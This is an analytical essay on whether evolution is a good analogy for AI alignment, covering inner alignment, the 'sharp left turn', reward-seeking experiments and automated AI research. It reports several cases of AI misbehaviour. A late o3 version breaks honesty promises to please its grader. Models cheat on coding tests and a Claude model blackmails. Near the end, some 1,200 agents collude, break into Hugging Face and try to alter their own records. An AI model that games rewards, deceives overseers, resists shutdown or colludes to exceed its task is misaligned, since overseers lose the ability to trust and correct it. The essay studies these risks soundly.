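Yudkowsky and Soares infer that gradient descent is less likely than evolution to produce real honesty. Our ancestors had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. A genome is too small to store a complete guide to lying, so genes that made people care about honesty were a simpler solution. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it depends less on that shortcut. They grant that training also somewhat favors simple solutions, and that most evolved species did not come to care about honesty as humans did.

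A result from Koulakov and colleagues gives this argument some support. They trained a simulated cheetah to run forward as fast as possible. With ordinary training, it often found odd solutions, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. Networks that were compressed 4.9-fold learned only conventional running, and they adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. The researchers trained both kinds of network with gradient descent, so the difference came from the bottleneck, not the optimisation method. But this is only one simple task, and it does not show that caring about honesty takes fewer genes than faking it.

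Critics of the evolution analogy find the same difference reassuring. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that humans became far more capable in a short stretch of evolutionary time for reasons specific to evolution, so their jump doesn't support the prediction that AI will make a similar one during training by gradient descent.

A similar argument applies to goals. Evolution could change the connections that make a person want something only indirectly, by selecting genes that affect how brains grow and learn according to their effect on reproduction. Gradient descent adjusts a network's connections directly after every batch of data. Human desires may depart from genetic fitness, as the use of contraception might suggest. If they do so because evolution's control was so indirect, the same failure need not occur in AI.

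The two conclusions are compatible. More direct control should make a network fit its training better than people fit the demands of reproduction. But if the training rewards convincing lies as much as honesty, a closer fit will not make the network honest. Whichever mapping is right, Byrnes expects "very difficult inner alignment problems", meaning problems with the goals the trained system ends up with.

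## Human desires and genetic fitness: what they imply for an AI's goals

The best-known argument from evolution to AI is about goals. It relies on inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's own offspring and also its effect on the offspring of relatives, weighted by relatedness. A niece shares about half as many of your genes as a child does, so helping your sister raise two extra daughters counts as much as having one child yourself. The argument goes like this:

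1. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. People nevertheless want other things. They enjoy sex while using contraception, and they enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy.
3. Training shapes an AI in a similar way, by favouring whatever scores well.
4. An AI may therefore want something other than what its training rewarded.

The human example is enough to prove that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. It does not by itself prove the stronger conclusion that this will happen to advanced AI, that nobody can predict what the AI will want instead, and that the result will be disastrous.

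One example can't prove the strong conclusion. Premise 3 would have to hold for the particular features of evolution that separated human desires from fitness, as Bartha's standard for analogies requires. We would also need a reason to think that whatever the AI wants instead would be bad for people.

### The case for a gap

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues stated the weak conclusion in technical terms. They pointed out that training might produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal might differ from the one the programmers trained for. They called this the inner alignment problem and used humans as one example.

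They also suggested why selection might favor a substitute goal. A baby that cared only about its genes would have to work out how hunger and pain affect its future descendants before it knew how to react to either, while one that simply dislikes hunger and pain reacts well enough at once.

Many people want children very much, which is an obvious objection to premise 2. Defenders of the argument answer that loving your children is different from wanting to spread your genes. If your children could move their minds into computers and no longer had genomes, you would probably still love them. Or suppose a surgeon offered to replace your enjoyment of art and scenery with a device that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food. A creature that cared only about fitness would accept, provided the operation did not make it less attractive to partners. These examples show that people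 do not maximise fitness, but they do not show how far human desires have diverged from it.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Human ancestors who liked sweet food got more energy, but it would have been hard to predict from this that people would invent sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to match its training only while its options are limited. An AI that obeys people now might, with more power, invent "its own sucralose version of subservience".

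The economist Robin Hanson quotes these passages in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), and objects that the argument proves too much. Our human descendants will also change through selection and culture, so by the same reasoning they should end up with worthless values and kill anyone weaker than themselves. A commenter replied that random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, but a competent engineer can change the design safely. The reply is fair, but it raises the question of whether developers can steer training well enough, which we can't learn from evolution because nobody steered it.

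The philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues that AI developers can test a model in many environments, shape its behaviour directly, look inside it and train away a desire for power, none of which evolution could do. Some defenders answer that this misreads the book. They say the analogy shows only that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The strong conclusion also requires that some of the complications are hard to notice or fix, and that the worst ones appear only after an AI has thought for longer, revised its own goals or built other AIs.

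Other readers doubt that the book makes this distinction so clearly. The version with the distinction is still the better argument, because it doesn't use evolution to prove that developers will fail. It relies mostly on the problems that appear late.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argues that developers will have time to deal with such problems because AIs will pass through many stages between powerless and unstoppable. Microsoft, for instance, has an intermediate level of power, since it would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. On this view, developers can observe what goes wrong at each stage and correct it. This should work for problems that show up at the intermediate stages, but it would not work for a motive that has no visible effect until the AI is powerful enough to act on it.

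### Did selection have a target?

Premise 1 treats fitness as a target of selection. Some critics say fitness is only a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait. Suppose a moth breeder lets every light moth breed but only half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth leaves 100 young, the average fitness is 100 for light moths and 50 for dark ones. The breeder selected for lightness, and the fitness figures are only a measure of the result.

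The same can happen without a breeder. In England's industrial cities, birds found light moths more easily against sooty surfaces, so dark moths became more common. When the air got cleaner, light moths became common again. On this view, selection never had one constant target. It favoured particular traits in people, such as caring for children and sexual jealousy, and people still have those traits. If developers steadily train an AI towards one goal, it should then pursue that goal more faithfully than people pursue fitness.

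Defenders reply that the breeder chooses a colour and so determines which moths reproduce, whereas with the birds, the surroundings determine which moths survive and therefore which colour becomes common. Survival and reproduction explain both the rise of dark moths and their decline, which a fixed preference for one colour could not. Similarly, a Go program trained by playing against copies of itself may adopt a tactic that beats weak opponents and drop it once they learn to counter it, while the rule for winning stays the same.

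Selecting for one trait also favours any trait that accompanies it under the conditions of selection, whichever side is right about the word "target". A liking for sweetness and a liking for energy-rich food had much the same effect before there were sweeteners such as sucralose, which provide almost no energy. Being honest and looking honest to graders may likewise have the same effect throughout an AI's training. Keeping the target constant would not separate the two, so it does not justify the critics' optimism about AI.

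### How far people have departed from fitness

People were limiting the size of their families long before modern contraception, the example writers often use to illustrate premise 2. Jacob Cannell notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that devices like condoms go back at least 5,000 years. Some foraging peoples have also practised infanticide. Bugos and McCarthy, who did fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, reported in 1984 that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide.

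Foragers generally have smaller families than farmers, because they have to carry small children from camp to camp, while farmers can put children to work. So people have probably always weighed children against other things. Most still want them. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any.

This corrects the history but only partly answers the argument. When food was scarce, another baby could endanger the older children, so parents who had fewer may have left more descendants. A prosperous couple who stop at one child usually have no such reason. Falling birth rates also fit what defenders of the argument claim, which is that old desires now have different effects, not that people have acquired new ones.

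Cannell goes further and says that selection succeeded. He measures success by the number of gene copies, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. He also argues that if intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, we should find ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders died out, and as far as he knows there are none.

A commenter replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than other members of the species, but once everyone carries it, each has 10% fewer than before. The gene still takes over and the species shrinks, much as the trees in the earlier example grew taller while their average fitness fell. Measured by how much they spread their genes relative to others, many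 people do badly, since they could have more children and choose not to.

Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and between species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. Selection between species is probably too weak to make total numbers the right measure, but he is right that humans have not failed so far. Their history shows that a species can have goals other than fitness without disaster for its genes.

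However, the reason for this good outcome may not apply to AI. People who live for art or good food need living human bodies to pursue those desires, and most of them have some children, so their genes survive too. An AI that pursued its own goals might not need people at all.

### New surroundings and small genomes

People who make this argument often describe our ancestors as being in training and modern people as being in deployment, the stage when an AI is in use. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope objects that a person born today is instead a new training run in new surroundings, because a brain learns throughout life from its own rewards and errors. If two networks trained from scratch on different data behaved differently, we would learn little about how a single trained network behaves when its surroundings change.

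Whether Pope is right depends on what we count as the trained system. Ancestral and modern brains are separate training runs, but they grew from similar genomes, and selection acted on the genomes. If we count the genome as the trained system, then one system did move into a new environment, where it still produced brains that liked sugar. An AI company, however, gives its users copies of a finished network and does not grow a new one for each user from a genome. Pope's objection therefore weakens premise 3 for a model whose weights stay fixed. It is less effective against worries about the company's next model if that model is trained from scratch with similar rewards but on different data.

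Another objection is that it was almost impossible for selection to make humans want to spread their genes. A small genome would have had to produce this very abstract desire in adults, whatever they learned in childhood. For most of history nobody had the concept of a gene, so the brain contained nothing for such a desire to refer to. On this view, the human case shows that we would fail to give an AI the right goals if we could choose only its architecture and learning rule, but nobody plans to do it that way.

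Barnett and colleagues agree, and think learning within a lifetime is a better comparison, as in the second mapping described earlier. If a child grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, we can predict fairly reliably that the child will come to think so too.

Defenders reply that even direct control over every connection does not determine how a system will behave in conditions its training did not cover. The child could learn that lending at interest is wrong, or only that it is wise to say so, and the parents might not find out which until the child moved away.

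Still, the objection about genomes weakens premise 3. If selection could hardly have produced a desire for fitness, its failure to do so is weak evidence about a process that could produce the intended desire. Before reinforcement learning, a language model has already been trained on text about honesty, what developers want from AI, and how they score it. Reinforcement learning could strengthen a goal based on any of these. This makes success more likely than it was for evolution, but the model could also come to aim at the score itself, an outcome that evolution could hardly have produced.

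### What AI systems already show

The weak conclusion no longer needs support from biology. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two cases from machine learning in which a system did well in training for the wrong reason. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. These cases show only that such failures can happen, but because they involve gradient descent, they support the conclusion without relying on premise 3.

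Barnett and colleagues think that direct evidence about AI should replace the analogy. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables, and that no observation of today's models could count against the pair's theory. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book does list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by a Claude model, regular cheating on coding tasks by another, and antisemitic outbursts from xAI's chatbot Grok. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what we should expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are familiar human failings and that they are rare.

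They have a point about the word "alien", but premise 4 doesn't depend on it. If developers want working code and a model regularly cheats to pass the tests, the model is pursuing something they did not intend, even if cheating is a human failing. Whether the model's goals are alien does matter for the strong conclusion, since we can predict human failings better than alien ones.

The two sides also disagree about how much a model's friendly behaviour tells us about its motives. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is weak evidence, because developers trained the model until it acted that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say the same of anyone. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but we should not believe that without specific evidence.

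The comparison would be closer if the colleague's job had depended for years on appearing generous. We might then suspect a motive other than generosity, though hardly a murderous one. To find out, we would need a situation in which a generous person and someone trying to please the boss would act differently. Højmark et al., who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, have built such a situation for language models.

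### Testing whom a model tries to please

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program, scores the model's attempts at a task. The model could learn to do what its developers intended, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed about its grader. They used a language model to write thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In these documents, the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy does what it believes the grader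 prefers, the model is a reward-seeker.

Most of the preferences concerned harmless coding style, like whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents described only what each authority liked. If they had shown AI models acting on those preferences, the model might simply have imitated that behavior.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and sided with the users.

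An earlier version of the method, which described only one authority at a time, failed for another reason. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership supported EU law, and adopted the style. Describing two authorities who disagree prevents this. With that change, in tests on short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

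The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and EU law, the results changed little.

The most striking figures come from a task in which the model has explicitly promised to be honest with a supervisor and has to break that promise to complete its work. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other set described the reverse.

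| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For the coding tests, the researchers measured such differences in log-odds, because a percentage close to 0 or 100 has little room to move. If $p_1$ is the rate of some behaviour when the grader is said to reward it, and $p_2$ is the rate when the grader is said to reward the opposite, the gap is

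$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

For the broken promises, this is 0.75 early in training and 4.2 late. The belief that the grader rewards finishing therefore roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplies them by 68 in the late one.

The early version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The trend also varied between coding tests. Højmark and colleagues limit their claim about reward-seeking to the kinds of task they tried, and safety training might have changed the result.

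They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in versions that had learned to cheat on tests.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more of a reward-seeker, but it doesn't always do so. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and could not reproduce the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

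### The reverse of the human case

The o3 result undermines one part of the argument from evolution but supports another, the claim that a model can act against its developers' wishes because of what it learned in training. In the documents that led to the 87% figure, OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but the model mostly broke its promise.

Selection gave people a taste for sugar and sex but no desire for fitness itself. The late version of o3, by contrast, seems to pursue something close to the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses its title as a term for AIs that aim at whatever gets them selected. It describes reward-seeking as a natural possibility because the goal is simple and needs no extra reasoning to connect it to reward. A person who wanted only to maximise inclusive genetic fitness would be a fitness-seeker, but hardly anyone wants only that.

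This weakens premise 3, because training and evolution seem to have produced different kinds of gap. It also counts against the claim that nobody can predict what an AI will want. Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith described models of this kind in 2022 and 2023, before the experiment. And if a model follows its beliefs about its grader, we can predict much of its behaviour from those beliefs, at least while it thinks a grader is present.

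A reward-seeker has no clear reason to behave well once it believes that no grader is watching, or that the grader can no longer affect it. The experiment cannot show whether a model wants a high score for its own sake. A model with quite different goals might please its grader to avoid being retrained, and its behaviour would depend on its beliefs in the same way. So the experiment does not rule out the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

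### Why a trait spreads during training

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues directly study why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures responsible, and they checked it against real training runs on several models. Biologists use the Price equation to answer a similar question about populations, but here researchers can measure what training favours instead of inferring it from biology. If the framework holds up, they won't need premise 3 to predict what training does to a model.

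The framework predicts that making training more varied without adding computation favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The earlier *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis using a toy model in which reward-seeking could start out very unlikely and still take over if the training was varied enough.

To see how this could work, suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit that works only there or by figuring out what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. Each of 1,000 training steps multiplies the strength of every approach that works in the current environment by 1.02. Each habit starts with a strength of 1, and figuring out what the grader rewards starts at one millionth.

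| Environments | Steps per habit | Final strength of each habit | Final strength of working out what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 million | 400 |
| 2 | 500 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 | 400 |

Habits work much better than the general strategy of seeking reward when there are only one or two environments, but much worse when there are ten. Trying to do what the developers intended is also a general strategy, and variety helps both strategies equally if the graders always reward what the developers intended. Grading mistakes favour reward-seeking, because only a reward-seeking model can benefit from them. Developers would therefore need accurate graders as well as varied tasks to avoid reward-seeking.

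Good traits can also spread beyond the tasks used to train them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations from fields like health, science and education. On over 80% of more than 50 independent benchmarks, it did better than a model that had received the same amount of computation without this training. The gains extended to fields outside the training and persisted when testers pressured the model to misbehave.

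This is evidence against the strong conclusion, since training produced roughly the behaviour the developers wanted, including in situations not covered in training. But a reward-seeker that had learned what graders reward might also do well on these benchmarks. Researchers could test for this by giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether its grader rewards honesty, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and seeing whether both stay honest.

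## Human culture and the speed of AI progress

Good behaviour on today's benchmarks may not last if a later model suddenly becomes far more capable. Nate Soares predicted this in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) and called it the "sharp left turn". He expects some team to build an AI whose abilities extend so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the world largely on its own. He thinks the training meant to align it will fail at the same time.

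Soares imagines a company that has trained an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities improve sharply. Its reasoning skill carries over to new situations, but its willingness to be switched off does not.

He expects this difference because many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately. False beliefs lead to failed predictions in any environment, so experience corrects them, but it does not correct a goal that differs from the developers' if both goals lead to the same behaviour in training. An AI with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not pursue the goal afterwards.

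Soares uses humans as his main example because he knows of no other case in which a general intelligence developed. Selection never favoured good rocket engineers, yet people landed on the moon. A graph of the highest altitude or heaviest cargo that any animal had managed would bend sharply upwards when humans began to build machines. But people's growing understanding did not make them want genetic fitness. Soares adds that he does not mean an AI that redesigns itself, since humans cannot redesign their own brains and still far outperform chimpanzees.

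### Pope's calculation

Quintin Pope agrees that the human rise was abrupt. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he attributes it to culture, a cause he thinks AI training lacks. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Human culture let each generation keep part of what the previous one had learned.

Pope estimates how much this was worth. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. Then one brain makes

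$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

updates in the time that selection takes to change the gene pool once. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000, that still leaves about 126,000 updates per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

The calculation treats one brain update as equal to a whole generation of selection, which Pope considers conservative. We can check the result against the earlier estimate that selection added about four bits per generation to the human genome. For culture to be 126,000 times as fast, it would have to gain about 500,000 bits per generation, or some 10,000 words of plain text. That is easy to believe of the past few centuries but harder of the Stone Age, when tools could stay much the same for thousands of years. So the ratio may be a fair estimate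 of how fast a well-developed culture can gain information, but it doesn't explain when or why culture sped up.

### Why AI training has no such reserve

Pope argues that evolution produced a huge amount of learning and kept discarding it. AI developers would be in a similar position only if they repeatedly trained a network for billions of steps, deleted it, and started again with a slightly adjusted training program. Instead, they put most of their computing power into one large training run. OpenAI used much smaller models to plan the training of GPT-4, and Pope doubts that all the experiments together used as much computation as the final run.

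Developers do discard something when they train each new model from scratch. But each leading model uses far more computation than the one before, so the waste is small by comparison. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used

$$\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{1000} + \dots = \tfrac{1}{9}$$

as much as the newest one. Reusing all of that work would save about 11%, which is tiny next to a factor of 100,000.

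Pope still thinks AI could progress very fast in either of two ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, and progress would accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or AIs could seek out new training data for themselves, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and to leave more time for testing. He considers the second riskier, because models get their values mainly from their data.

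He also expects alignment methods to keep working as AI research advances. He listed eight such methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected no catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance, though he based this on judgement rather than an experiment. The advances were also modest compared with the leap Soares has in mind, so their compatibility with existing methods is only weak evidence against Soares's prediction.

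### Did passing on knowledge cause the human rise?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that Pope has the biology wrong. Many animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young, the young imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In two regions of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys have plenty of capacity for imitation. If passing on what brains learn was such an easy gain, it is odd that it went unused for so long in evolution.

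Pope's arithmetic strengthens this objection. By his figures, culture would keep pace with genes if it preserved one part in 1.26 billion of what a brain learns. If a monkey species preserved one part in 100 million, its culture would advance 13 times as fast as its genes. No monkey species has shown such rapid cultural progress, so either monkeys preserve less than that, or the amount they preserve isn't the deciding factor.

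A commenter answered that animals pass on habits without improving on them. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each generation discovers ten useful techniques and passes on a share $s$ of everything it knows. Its stock of techniques then levels off at

$$K = \frac{10}{1-s}$$

which is 20 if it passes on half, 100 if it passes on 90%, and 1,000 if it passes on 99%. A species could therefore copy fairly well for millions of years with little to show for it, then gain a great deal from copying slightly better. This partly rescues Pope's account, because the loss of knowledge would still be what held animals back.

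But other explanations also fit. Kulveit mentions fire, language and easier cooperation as possible causes, and suggests that culture may have begun a second evolutionary process, in which ideas compete and spread. Children today absorb far more knowledge than young chimpanzees, but humans have had about ten thousand generations to adapt to culture, so this ability may have evolved after culture began. Similarly, the tameness of Chihuahuas doesn't show that the wolves they descend from were unusually tame.

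Kulveit also describes a fantasy world in which repeating one 128-bit spell makes an ancestor 50% fitter. Such ancestors could have had ample capacity to pass on the spell long before anyone discovered it. If the human rise depended on a discovery like that, AI progress could jump suddenly too, even without a reserve of discarded learning. Kulveit claims only that we know too little to rule this out.

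### Can an explained example still be evidence?

Pope concludes that the human rise is no evidence about AI if we know what caused it and AI development lacks that cause. He compares evolution to a car company run by clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. The company's cars explode, but other car makers can't learn anything from that because they don't use landmines.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (Mowshowitz, 2023). If such a company had come to dominate the market, he says, we would have a reason to trust car makers less. He argues that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, we would surely find that reassuring about AI, so what we actually see should worry us at least a little.

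Pope answered in terms of probability. Let $J$ be the human jump in ability, and $G$ the hypothesis that learning systems have a general tendency to make such jumps. Observing $J$ multiplies the odds of $G$ by

$$\frac{P(J \mid G)}{P(J \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Pope thinks both probabilities are close to 1, because the loss of learning at death made a jump almost certain whether or not there is a general tendency. The ratio is then about 1, so the human case has no effect on the odds. He regards Mowshowitz's imaginary world as nearly impossible.

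The answer depends on how confident we are in Pope's explanation. Suppose a jump was certain if he is right. Suppose also that if he is wrong, a jump was certain under $G$ and had a 10% chance otherwise.

| Confidence in Pope's explanation | Effect on the odds of a general tendency |
|---|---|
| 90% | multiplied by 1.1 |
| 50% | multiplied by 1.8 |
| 10% | multiplied by 5.3 |

Mowshowitz is right that a likely explanation leaves some of the evidence standing, though it can leave very little. Kulveit's objection therefore matters more to the dispute, because it directly affects how confident we should be. Since the cause of the human rise is this uncertain, the human case seems to be modest evidence for a general tendency.

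Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two routes to fast progress closely resemble human culture. He compares AIs that improve AI training to people who work out how to teach others, and AIs that gather data to people who write textbooks. He adds that a few years of AI-driven progress would be abrupt by historical standards, because farming societies lasted millennia and industrial ones centuries. Pope replied that speed alone does not make a sharp left turn, which also requires AI to become much more general and its existing alignment to break.

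### Learning that continues after training

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but still expects a sharp left turn. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), he says Pope looked at only one of three ingredients of human progress. People produce and share ideas, which language models also do. But people also judge which ideas make sense and keep building on the good ones without limit.

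A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. The language models of early 2025 could accumulate new knowledge only within a single session or when people trained them again. They could check their answers reliably in areas like chess and formal proof, but not in law or military strategy. Byrnes expects later AIs to judge and accumulate ideas in every field, and he calls the transition to such AIs the "sharp left turn". He thinks it will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

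He distinguishes this from AI that does AI research. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors 100,000 years ago, yet humanity has since gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. The human equivalent of AIs building better AIs would be early humans breeding more intelligent descendants, which they didn't do.

An AI that keeps learning would keep finding new options, such as technologies that nobody had considered when it was trained. Byrnes worries that these options might change its motives. He accepts that developers can supervise AIs, which evolution never did with people, and calls this an important difference. But he doubts that people will stay closely involved once AIs can make discoveries without them.

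### AI that does AI research

Since Pope wrote, AI companies have begun to follow the first of his two routes. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI cannot yet design and build its own successor without people.

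Writing code is only part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments and interpret the results, using eight AI research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data. Each model described its experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the researchers compared the models with the best expert attempt at each task.

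The main measure is a multiplier, which is the computation the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computation the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computation and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a plausible range of about 1.2 to 4.4. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that.

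The quality of the final results relative to the experts' improved at a steady rate, doubling about every 15 months. The two measures can differ this much because progress on a task usually slows as a run goes on. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 10 hours and spends another 30 hours on the rest. A model whose score is always 10% higher than the expert's will match the expert's final score after about 11 hours. Its multiplier is nearly 4, although its final score is only 10% higher.

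Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the best runs for original ideas. None contained an important component that was new to the literature. This may be due more to the tasks than to the models, because none of the human submissions contained one either. But the best experts measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

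These results bear on two of Byrnes's ingredients. Models can build on their own findings within a run. Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. They have more trouble judging ideas without a reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models judged pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while humans agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

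### From better researchers to faster progress

If AIs do more of the research, and the research produces better AIs, progress could feed on itself. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, describe the condition for this with a number $r$. Roughly, $r$ is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AIs do all the research, twice the efficiency means twice as much research per day. Each doubling of total effort then takes

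$$2^{1-r}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.5, each takes 41% longer, and progress slows.

One analysis of three areas of AI research put $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at those values, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimate comes from limited data and assumes that nothing else holds progress back. The need for computing power to run experiments could slow progress, as could large training runs, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for such an acceleration, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

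This process works differently from the human rise, in which knowledge accumulated while brains stayed much the same. In AI research, people were already accumulating knowledge in papers and code, and the main change is that the researchers themselves improve. Culture let humans keep knowledge that each generation had been losing, whereas AI research has to produce each new gain, and $r$ determines whether the gains grow or shrink.

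In one respect, AI progress partly resembles the growth of human culture. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AIs matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. This capacity looks more like an untapped reserve than Pope allowed for, and it would become available fairly suddenly once AIs were good enough. But companies already use those computers to train models, run experiments and serve customers, so the reserve does not consist of wasted learning.

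So far, the likeness to the human case is mainly in a predicted period of much faster progress, which has not happened yet. Such a period would confirm only half of Soares's prediction, because he also expects alignment to fail as abilities leap ahead. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Training failed to keep these agents within their task during the present, more gradual progress. This is evidence that alignment can fail without a sharp left turn, and a reason to doubt Pope's expectation that existing methods will keep working as AI improves.
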